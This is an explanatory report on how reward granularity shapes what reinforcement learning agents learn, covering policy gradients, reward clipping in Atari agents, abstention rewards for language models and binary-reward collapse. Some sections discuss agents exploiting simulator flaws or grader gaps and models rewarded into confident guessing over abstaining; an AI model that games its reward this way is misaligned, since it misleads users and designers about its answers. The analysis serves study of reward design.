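# How Reward Granularity Affects What Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn

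## What reward granularity is and how an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does instead of showing it the right answer. The score is the reward. Reward granularity is how many distinct values the reward can take and where the boundaries between them lie.

The designer of a robot that is learning to walk could set the reward equal to the robot's speed. This is a smooth reward, which changes gradually as behaviour changes. The designer could instead give 1 for any speed above one metre per second and 0 otherwise. This is a stepped reward, which is constant over ranges of behaviour and jumps at each threshold. A stepped reward with a single threshold is binary. Language model training involves the same choice, because a program may mark an answer simply right or wrong, or may give it partial marks.

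### Policy, reward and return

In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. The rule for picking actions is the policy:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$$

The policy gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, usually the weights of a neural network.

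The reward $R_{t+1}$ is the number that the agent receives after its action at time $t$. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return adds up the rewards in it:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

Chance enters twice, through the policy and through the environment, so one policy can produce many different episodes. The expected return averages over them:

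$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole episode. Training optimizes only $J$, so the designer's goals affect what the agent learns only to the extent that the rewards reflect them.

### The policy gradient

An agent can raise $J$ by computing its gradient, the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ increases $J$ fastest, and taking a step in that direction. This gradient is hard to compute directly because $\theta$ affects the return only through the actions it makes likely. The reward for those actions may come from a physics simulator, a human judge or a unit test, and most of these have no usable derivative.

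A small identity gets around this. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of an episode. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, the gradient of the average return is itself an average, $\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)]$, and the agent can estimate an average by sampling. The log-probability of an episode splits into a sum, with one term for the starting state, one for each action and one for each response of the environment. Only the action terms contain $\theta$, so the others vanish when differentiated. As Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives, this leaves

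$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

An update along the score-function gradient makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to the return that came with it. "Score" here is the statistical term for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, not a grade. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, the algorithm that follows this gradient directly.

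The return appears in this formula only as a number that multiplies the score. The formula doesn't require the derivative of the reward, so it applies equally to smooth rewards and rewards with jumps. Changing the granularity changes the weights on the sampled actions, and it can affect this kind of learner only through those weights.

The same formula applies to language models, with different notation. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the complete answer $y$ as the action, so each sample contributes $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

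Estimates of this kind are noisy. A lucky episode pushes up the probability of every action in it, including the bad ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$, a reference level that may depend on the state but not on the action the agent sampled:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

Subtracting the baseline $b$ from the return $G_t$ recentres the weights, so an action gains probability only if its return exceeds $b$. $G_t$ counts rewards only from time $t$ onwards because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The baseline does not change the expected gradient. The action probabilities sum to 1 for every $\theta$, so the average score is zero, and so is the average of the score multiplied by $b$.

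The quantity in brackets is the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - b(s_t)$$

The advantage measures how much better the sampled behaviour scored than the baseline. Textbooks often use the term only for the exact version, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there.

Baselines usually reduce noise, but they can also increase it. Williams's theorem covers every valid baseline and gives no basis for choosing among them. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two actions, worth 0 and 1, where the policy picks the better one with probability $p$. Without a baseline, the variance of the gradient estimate is $p(1-p)^3$. With the exact expected reward as the baseline, which is the natural choice, it is $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$. This baseline removes the variance entirely at $p = 0.5$, but increases it whenever $p$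 exceeds two thirds, and makes it 64 times larger at $p = 0.9$. The increase occurs because a failure has weight zero without a baseline and produces no update, whereas with this baseline each rare failure produces a large one.

### Granularity, density and the time step

Reward granularity, reward density and time-step length are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses the same words for all three. Granularity, as above, is about the reward's values. Density is how often the agent receives informative reward during an episode. Time-step length is the time between one decision and the next. A designer can change any one of these without changing the other two.

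*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which concerns models that operate graphical interfaces, includes an experiment that varies only granularity. The researchers divided the same reward range, −1 to 1, into 2, 4, 6 or 8 levels. Average benchmark scores were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8 per cent, respectively. They continued with six levels, though a spread of 0.4 points is weak evidence for choosing any of the four over the others.

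It would be a mistake to conclude that the number of levels never matters. The researchers behind *CoRPO* (2025) compared a scale running from 0 to 10 with one that had only the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. With the coarser scale, the average score over 16 sampled answers rose from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those in training, while the score for the best of the 16 slipped from 0.85 to 0.83. (The coarse scale also has a double-width gap in the middle, so the count of levels was not the only difference.)

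*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards of different density. GRPO, group-relative policy optimisation, scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt. In its ordinary form, a program checks the final answer to a maths problem, and every token of the solution gets the same credit. The denser alternative cuts the solution into six segments. At each cut, the model writes some continuations and the same program checks their final answers. Each segment then gets credit for the change in success rate from its start to its end. With one continuation per cut, the learner gets more checks, but each is as coarse as before because it still returns either 0 or 1.

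Whether the extra signal helps depends on whether runs are compared by updates or by tokens. With four continuations per cut, the denser reward led by 1.5 points after an equal number of updates. But the continuations took up 91 per cent of the tokens the model generated, so at an equal token budget the denser version made only 50 updates to the plain version's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. The version with one continuation used fewer tokens per update but still finished 6.8 points behind.

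Running a machine's controller at a different rate changes only the time step. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) had agents control a simulated servo arm at target intervals of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds. A reward still follows every decision, but a four-second episode holds roughly 100, 50 or 33 decisions. If the designer leaves the reward per decision unchanged, halving the interval about doubles the sum of rewards for identical motion, which can spoil comparisons between intervals. The standard correction multiplies each reward by the interval $\Delta$ and replaces the discount $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{\Delta}$, so a discount of 0.25 per second becomes about 0.95 per 40-millisecond step.

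The vocabulary in published work is no help here. De Asis and Sutton write of the "granularity" of time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the word for whether a criterion applies to a token, a reasoning step or a whole response, which is closer to density. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes the other way and labels a pass/fail reward "sparse" and a partial-credit reward "dense", although partial credit mainly adds values to the score. (The pass/fail reward in that work raised success on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 training steps. On the puzzle FlowFree, where the model started at 2.4 per cent, it did essentially nothing.)

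Part of the confusion comes from how people measure density. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines it as the share of transitions whose reward exceeds a base value, typically zero, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that conventional definitions of sparsity also count only non-zero rewards. Replacing the walking robot's speed reward with the pass mark changes the granularity, but it also lowers the density measured this way, because every slow step now earns zero. The robot still receives a reward after every step, though, and a 0 is informative when faster walking would have earned a 1.

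A reward can take endlessly many values and still be nearly flat where the agent happens to be. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a model in which an agent must end up close to a target. The main reward is a smooth bell-shaped bump around the target, and most of it depends on where the agent finishes. Vastola and Rajan separate how few actions earn high reward from how rarely reward arrives. Splitting the episode into more steps barely affected how long the agent took to find the target, but by their formula, starting six effective target widths away instead of four multiplies the learning time nearly nine thousandfold. So it is not enough for a reward to be smooth; it also has to change noticeably over the actions the agent tries.

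### A running example

The simplest case that shows all this has one decision per episode and no state. The agent draws an action from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and spread $\sigma$:

$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta, \sigma^2)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$, and $\sigma$ stays fixed for now. Williams worked out the score for this policy, $(a - \theta)/\sigma^2$, which is positive for actions above the current mean and negative for those below it. Each episode has only one reward, so the return equals that reward. The reward comes in two versions.

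$$r_{\text{ramp}}(a) = a \qquad\qquad r_{\text{step}}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \ge h \\ 0 & \text{if } a < h \end{cases}$$

The ramp is smooth and the step is binary, with its threshold at $h$. Both have the same density and time step because the agent acts once and receives one reward.

Suppose $\theta = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $h = 1$, and the agent draws the actions 0.4, 1.3 and 2.6 in three episodes. The ramp gives rewards equal to the actions, while the step gives 0, 1 and 1. Under the step, the last two actions tie, meaning that they are different behaviours with the same reward. The step has two plateaus, or regions where the reward does not change, one below $h$ and one above it. The expected reward is $\theta$ under the ramp and the probability of clearing the threshold under the step, which is about 16 per cent here.

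The rest of this report is organised around two questions: whether a coarser reward changes which behaviour is best, and whether it changes which behaviour training reaches. The answers can differ. A step reward might leave the best behaviour unchanged but give an agent that starts far below $h$ almost nothing to learn from.

Practitioners disagree about how fine-grained rewards should be. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a scoring tool that the company is now retiring, advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because gradual scores help the optimiser find which changes matter. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead rounds the continuous scores of reward models, the trained networks that grade responses no program can check. It does so because these networks often score equally good answers differently, and a policy can learn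 to exploit the difference.

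## Check whether a coarser reward changes which behaviour is best

If a coarser reward changes which policy has the highest expected return, better training takes the agent further from what the designer wanted. A designer can usually check for this on paper by listing a few candidate behaviours, writing down which outcomes each one produces and how often, and averaging each behaviour's reward under the original and coarser rewards.

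### Which changes to a reward are safe

Suppose the designer replaces every reward $r$ with $cr + d$, where $c$ is positive. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$J'(\pi) = c\,J(\pi) + d\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\right]$$

If every episode has the same length $T$, the last term is the same for all policies and their ranking stands. If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, $d$ becomes a payment for time. Take a robot that earns 10 for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Walking straight out takes 5 steps and returns 10, while wandering until a 20-step limit returns 0. Add 1 to the reward at every step and the totals are 15 and 20, so the robot should now wander. Multiplication alone ($d = 0$) is always safe. (Some additions that vary from step to step are safe too. Potential-based shaping, covered in a later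 section, is the main example.)

No other function of the reward is safe in general. Suppose three outcomes are worth $l < m < h$, and a gamble gives $h$ with probability $p$ and $l$ otherwise, with $p$ chosen so that the gamble is worth $m$ on average. The gamble then ties with receiving $m$ for certain. A transformed reward $f$ keeps the tie only if $f(m) = p\,f(h) + (1-p)\,f(l)$, which puts $f(m)$ on the straight line between $f(l)$ and $f(h)$. This has to hold for every such trio, so $f$ has to be a straight line. Rounding, clipping and thresholding aren't straight lines, so each of them misorders some pair of behaviours, though a given task may not offer the agent such a pair.

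It doesn't take an exotic pair. Let behaviour A always score 0.6, and let behaviour B score 1.0 or 0.4 with equal chance.

| Reward | A | B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| 1 if the score is at least 0.3 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1 if the score is at least 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 if the score is at least 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Score clipped at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Score rounded to the nearest 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

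The number of reward levels doesn't predict whether a coarser reward changes which behaviour is best. Three of these rewards are binary, and they give three different results depending on the threshold. Clipping leaves rewards below the cap unchanged but still reverses the ranking, as any cap between 0.6 and 0.8 would.

B loses under the 0.5 threshold because a threshold reward measures only the probability of clearing the mark, not the margin. A stepped reward can therefore encourage or discourage risk, whereas the raw score does neither. In the running example, a higher mean $\theta$ is better under both the ramp and the step. But if training can also adjust the spread $\sigma$, the two rewards can rank behaviours differently, because $\sigma$ affects the expected reward only under the step. With the step's threshold at 1, doubling $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 raises the success rate of an agent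 with a mean of 0 from 16 to 31 per cent, but lowers that of an agent with a mean of 2 from 84 to 69 per cent.

Coarsening is much less dangerous when each behaviour leads to one certain outcome and the designer coarsens the total reward for the whole episode. A higher total then never gets a lower coarse reward, although the two may tie. Coarsening each step's reward separately is riskier because it can reverse the ranking. For example, two steps worth 0.4 each beat one step worth 0.7 followed by one worth 0. If each step instead earns 1 when its reward is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the first behaviour totals 0 and the second totals 1.

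A coarser reward can change which behaviour is best and still be the right reward. If a machined part outside its tolerance is scrap, for example, the real goal is to meet the tolerance, and a smooth score only approximates it. The arithmetic shows that two rewards disagree, but the designer still has to decide which one describes the task.

### What clipping did to Atari agents

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games with the same training settings. It estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Larger rewards produce larger updates, and games score on very different scales, so it is hard to find one step size that suits them all. DQN's designers therefore clipped every reward to the range −1 to 1. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) explain in *Graying the black box* that this was a way to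 keep training stable across games. Because Atari scores change by whole numbers, the only possible rewards after clipping were −1, 0 and 1.

Clipping changes nothing in some games, such as Pong, where rewards already lie between −1 and 1. It loses a lot of information in Ms. Pac-Man. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives that game's rewards as 25 for a pellet and up to 1,600 for a ghost. Clipping turns both into 1, so the agent maximises how often it scores instead of its total score. Ignoring discounting, it gets more reward for eating two pellets than for catching a 1,600-point ghost.

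Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method they named Pop-Art. It leaves the rewards alone and standardises the targets that the network learns to predict:

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is the target for $Q$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the targets' mean and spread (this is not the policy's $\sigma$). Whenever these estimates change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer of the network so that its predictions on the original scale do not change. This is a positive linear rescaling, so it can limit the size of the updates without changing which action has the highest value. The typical gradient sizes for 95 per cent of games spanned less than two orders of magnitude under Pop-Art, almost four under clipping and more than six with neither.

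The researchers then trained agents on 57 games for 200 million frames each and scored them relative to human and random play. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games. Its median gain over clipping was 0.4 per cent and its mean gain was 34 per cent, which suggests large gains on a minority of games. Scores improved dramatically on Centipede and Gopher, and rose from less than half the human level to near it on Frostbite. Scores on Video Pinball and Star Gunner fell substantially.

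The behaviour changed as the arithmetic suggests. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, whereas the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher. The agent trained on the true rewards learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds. Over that short horizon, the true reward was a worse proxy for the final score in this game than the clipped reward.

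This is good evidence that clipping changes what agents do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. DQN clipped both rewards and prediction errors. The Pop-Art version removed both kinds of clipping and added the standardisation, so the score differences reflect all three changes. The ghost-hunting is easier to attribute to the rewards, because a ghost and a pellet earn the same reward after clipping, and more training would give an agent no reason to value the ghost more.

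### A missing level can reward guessing

Clipping merged reward levels that the games already had. A grader for a language model can have too few levels from the start if it marks answers only as right or wrong, with no separate mark for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing is worth 0.3 and abstaining 0. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining still earns 0, guessing is worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ and the model should abstain. In general, with chance $p$ of being right and a cost $L$ for being wrong, answering pays when

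$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

When $L = 0$, the model should always guess. When $L = 1$, it should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and when $L = 3$, only if it is more than 75 per cent likely.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that rewarding abstention can have the same effect as penalising errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores $t$ and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting $t$ and dividing by $1 - t$ turns these scores into 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$. This is another positive linear rescaling, so a 75 per cent credit for abstaining creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3 for errors. By the same reasoning, if errors and abstentions both score 0, lowering both to −1 only changes the reward from $r$ to $2r - 1$, and guessing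 remains the best policy.

Kalai and colleagues study benchmarks, which influence training indirectly because developers use the scores to choose models and methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The researchers also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

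Several groups have added the missing level to the training reward itself. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents. One version earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other earned 0 instead of −1 for abstaining. Under the binary reward, the model got 60.3 per cent right and 39.5 per cent wrong, so it almost never abstained. With the third level, it got 56.6 per cent right and 19.4 per cent wrong. Correct answers fell further on average across four benchmarks, from 52.2 to 44.4 per cent, while errors fell from 47.7 to 18.8 per cent.

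They also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the formula above gives the confidence beyond which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. We can compare the results with this threshold.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
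| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the bar, as they should. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 points of abstentions, 6.1 of which came out of the correct answers. That is 63 per cent, inside the 50 to 75 per cent range that the theory predicts for questions between the two bars. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 fits the theory less well. Only 1.1 of the 8.6 added points, or 13 per cent, came out of correct answers, where the theory predicts 25 to 50 per cent. These are net differences between separately trained models, so the match is rough at best.

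Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, also scores an abstention as 0. If the measure gave half a point for each abstention, the 0.5 version would lead by 51.6 to 49.2 on their figures. The right value for the middle level depends on how much an error harms the user, which no training experiment can determine.

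Other work also finds that adjusting the middle reward level changes the model's behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the middle level during training, using how consistently the model answers across several attempts as a sign of its confidence. Their method beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

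Another approach has the model state its confidence and scores the statement. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and use the reward

$$R = v - (q - v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out at

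$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly, $q = p$. This earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest 30 per cent guess would earn −0.21, and the model would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong and report zero confidence, which earns 0. With the correctness term added, the honest guess earns 0.09. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would not work, because the same honest guess would earn about −0.31, again less than the deliberate error.

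Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent, against 63.0 with the plain binary reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. The reward accounted for most of this improvement, since prompting the binary-trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error to 0.34. On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21, which is lower than the binary-trained model's 0.46 but far too high for the stated confidence to be reliable.

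This reward never makes abstaining the best choice. It makes guessing harmless, provided that whoever reads the answer also reads the confidence.

### Ties, and what breaks them

A coarse reward may still give the best behaviour the highest score but give many other behaviours the same score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this in language models trained with a verifiable reward, where a program marks each output valid (1) or invalid (0). Every policy that produces only valid outputs has an expected reward of exactly 1, whether it gives the same answer every time or spreads its answers over everything valid. Among these policies, the reward therefore doesn't favour variety or penalise its loss.

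Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, the first three of which are valid. Before reinforcement learning, the base model produces a valid output half the time.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | $y_5$ | Expected reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
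| Single answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Nearly filtered | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Mostly $y_3$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.22 |

The filtered model is the base model with its invalid outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. It earns the same reward as the policy that always answers $y_1$.

A common addition to the training objective breaks the tie. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the base model $a$:

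$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)}$$

It is zero when the policy and the base model are identical, and large when the policy often produces outputs that the base model rarely would. The training objective becomes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the filtered model scores $1 - 0.069 = 0.931$ and the single answer scores $1 - 0.230 = 0.770$.

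If the policy can be any distribution at all, the best one under this objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

Every valid output's weight is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the valid outputs keep the proportions they had in the base model. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of invalid outputs approaches zero and the policy approaches the filtered model. At $\beta = 0$, there is no penalty and the valid outputs tie again. A weak penalty and no penalty therefore have quite different optima, although their objectives are almost equal.

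A real network cannot represent every distribution, so it may be unable to match the filtered model. Among the imperfect policies that remain, the one that is valid most often scores highest when $\beta$ is small. In the last two rows of the table, the nearly filtered policy is much closer to the ideal, but it is valid 93 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the policy that mostly answers $y_3$. Once $\beta$ drops below about 0.064, the five-point difference in validity outweighs the difference in KL, and the policy that mostly answers $y_3$ scores higher. Dymetman argues that language models are prone to this collapse because memorising one valid answer is easier than reproducing the right proportions over all of them, which requires coordination at every token. He presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

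He tests the idea on a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its last token matches its first, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The trained policy chooses the third token based only on the second, not the first. It put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout at $\beta = 0.2$, and 97 per cent on a single sequence at $\beta = 0.1$. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six valid sequences, which received almost none from the trained policy.

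The limits of the model account for only part of this collapse. A policy that never looks back at the first token can be fully valid on at most three sequences, because each middle token has to imply one particular first token. A policy that must always be valid therefore loses most of the nine. The further drop from three sequences to one is avoidable. Spreading over the three repeated-token sequences is just as valid and closer to the base model, so it scores higher at every positive $\beta$, but gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure with a less restricted policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. That policy also collapsed when the penalty was weak, but starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the problem. This suggests weakening the penalty in stages.

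Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning with right/wrong rewards improved a model's first attempt but reduced its coverage over many attempts, sometimes below the base model's. Ties and a weak KL penalty could plausibly explain this, but a three-token example can't show that they are the main cause.

A finer reward breaks the ties, but usually in favour of a single output. The policy that maximises expected reward then produces that output every time, so the collapse that a binary reward only permits becomes the optimum. A KL penalty softens this, but a small gap in scores can still have a large effect. With $\beta = 0.01$, a gap of 0.02 between two good answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by $e^2$, or about 7. The resulting loss of variety is reasonable if the gap reflects a real difference in quality, but has no benefit if the gap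 is noise in the grader.

### Whether sparse rewards leave room for surprises

A familiar argument in online discussions of AI safety starts from the same observation about ties. Suppose a two-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a distant summit. If training succeeds, the robot may have walked there, or it may have found a flaw in the physics simulator that throws it up the slope. If the designer instead scores every footstep, far fewer solutions score well, and the designer can predict more about the one that training finds. On this view, the danger of reinforcement learning comes from how many different solutions the reward allows. People who make the argument usually add that an agent guided only by such a rare reward will probably never find any of them.

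Dymetman's result supports the premise that a binary outcome reward gives the same score to everything that passes the check, including exploits. This leaves room for different behaviours because their scores tie, not because rewards are rare. A score for every step leaves just as much room if many ways of moving earn the same marks, while a single final score with many distinct values can leave very little. The robot example changes both how often the reward is given and what it measures, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

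Knowing how many policies tie for best reveals little about which of them training will reach. With a KL penalty and a flexible enough model, training reaches the base model with its failing outputs filtered out. Suppose the base model produces a certain exploit once in a million outputs and passes the check half the time. The filtered model then produces the exploit twice in a million. If the policy collapses, its outputs become even less varied, and the outcome depends more on the path that training took. A policy that collapses onto an exploit will use it nearly every time.

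This reassurance depends on how the base model already behaves. A language model starts with a strong tendency towards ordinary answers, but if a tenth of its passing outputs already use an exploit, filtering keeps that share at a tenth. The argument still mostly holds for a robot that starts from random movements, because it has no sensible gait to stay close to and training reinforces whichever passing behaviour it finds first.

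A more detailed reward doesn't guarantee the intended solution either. It narrows the set of best behaviours to those that score highest on the details, but the designer may have chosen the wrong details. The Time Pilot agent was trained on the game's full scoring, but it learned to chase the mothership and finished with fewer points.

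## Work out the gradient a stepped reward gives

Whether training reaches the best behaviour depends on the gradient, and the running example is simple enough to calculate it exactly.

### How fast the slope fades

Actions in the example are normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and spread $\sigma$, so the expected reward under the step is

$$J(\theta) = \Pr(a \ge h) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - h}{\sigma}\right)$$

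Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. The reward jumps at $h$ but $J$ does not, because a small rise in $\theta$ carries only a little probability across the threshold. $J$ therefore has a slope everywhere:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\left(\frac{\theta - h}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. Under the ramp, $J = \theta$, so the slope is 1 wherever the agent starts. Under the step, the slope shrinks as fast as the tail of the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$:

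| Mean below threshold by | Success rate | Gradient under the step | Chance that 64 episodes contain no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.108 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.009 | 92% |
| 2.5 | 0.00003% | 0.000003 | 99.998% |

The agent also has to estimate this slope from samples. When the mean is 1 below the threshold, 2.3 per cent of samples succeed, and their average score is about 4.7. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of 0.108. The estimate is right on average, but with a batch of 64 and the expected reward as the baseline, its standard error is about 0.09, nearly as large as the gradient. For the ramp, the standard error is 0.18 and the gradient is 1. A higher learning rate doesn't fix this because it multiplies the noise as much as the gradient.

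When the mean is 2.5 below, the agent succeeds about once in 3.5 million episodes, or once in 55,000 batches. In all the other batches the rewards tie at 0. The update is then zero, whether the agent uses no baseline or the batch's average reward. (Language model training runs into the same problem when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, which the next section covers.)

The slope is equally small far above the threshold, but there it does no harm, since nearly every action already succeeds.

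### Why some estimators miss the jump

All of this assumes a score-function gradient. The main alternative, the pathwise gradient, differentiates the reward itself. In the running example, the action can be written as $a = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal draw, and the reward for each draw is differentiated with respect to $\theta$. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (Levy and Ermon, 2018) gives the method's usual advantage, lower variance, and its main requirement, a differentiable reward. Under the ramp, every draw gives a derivative of 1, so the gradient estimate has no noise.

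Under the step, every draw gives a gradient of 0, because a tiny change in $\theta$ changes the reward only for a draw exactly on the threshold, which has probability zero. The score-function gradient avoids this problem because it uses the reward only as a weight.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analyse this step in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* They prove that the score-function estimate stays unbiased when rewards or physics contain jumps, provided that the policy adds Gaussian noise and the costs don't grow too fast. Their proof that the pathwise estimate is unbiased requires continuity. They also warn that choosing an estimator by its measured variance can mislead, because the pathwise estimate has zero variance on the step even though it is entirely wrong.

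Replacing the jump with a steep slope only partly helps. Suppose the reward rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 around $h$, with the mean again 1 below and $\sigma = 0.5$. The derivative is 100 inside that strip and 0 outside it, and about one draw in 900 lands inside. The pathwise estimate is now correct on average. But 93 per cent of batches of 64 contain no draw in the strip and give a gradient of 0, while a batch with one such draw gives about 1.6, some 14 times too much. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", because the estimator behaves as if it were biased at any realistic sample size. (Designers who smooth a hard constraint with a steep sigmoid face the same trade-off.)

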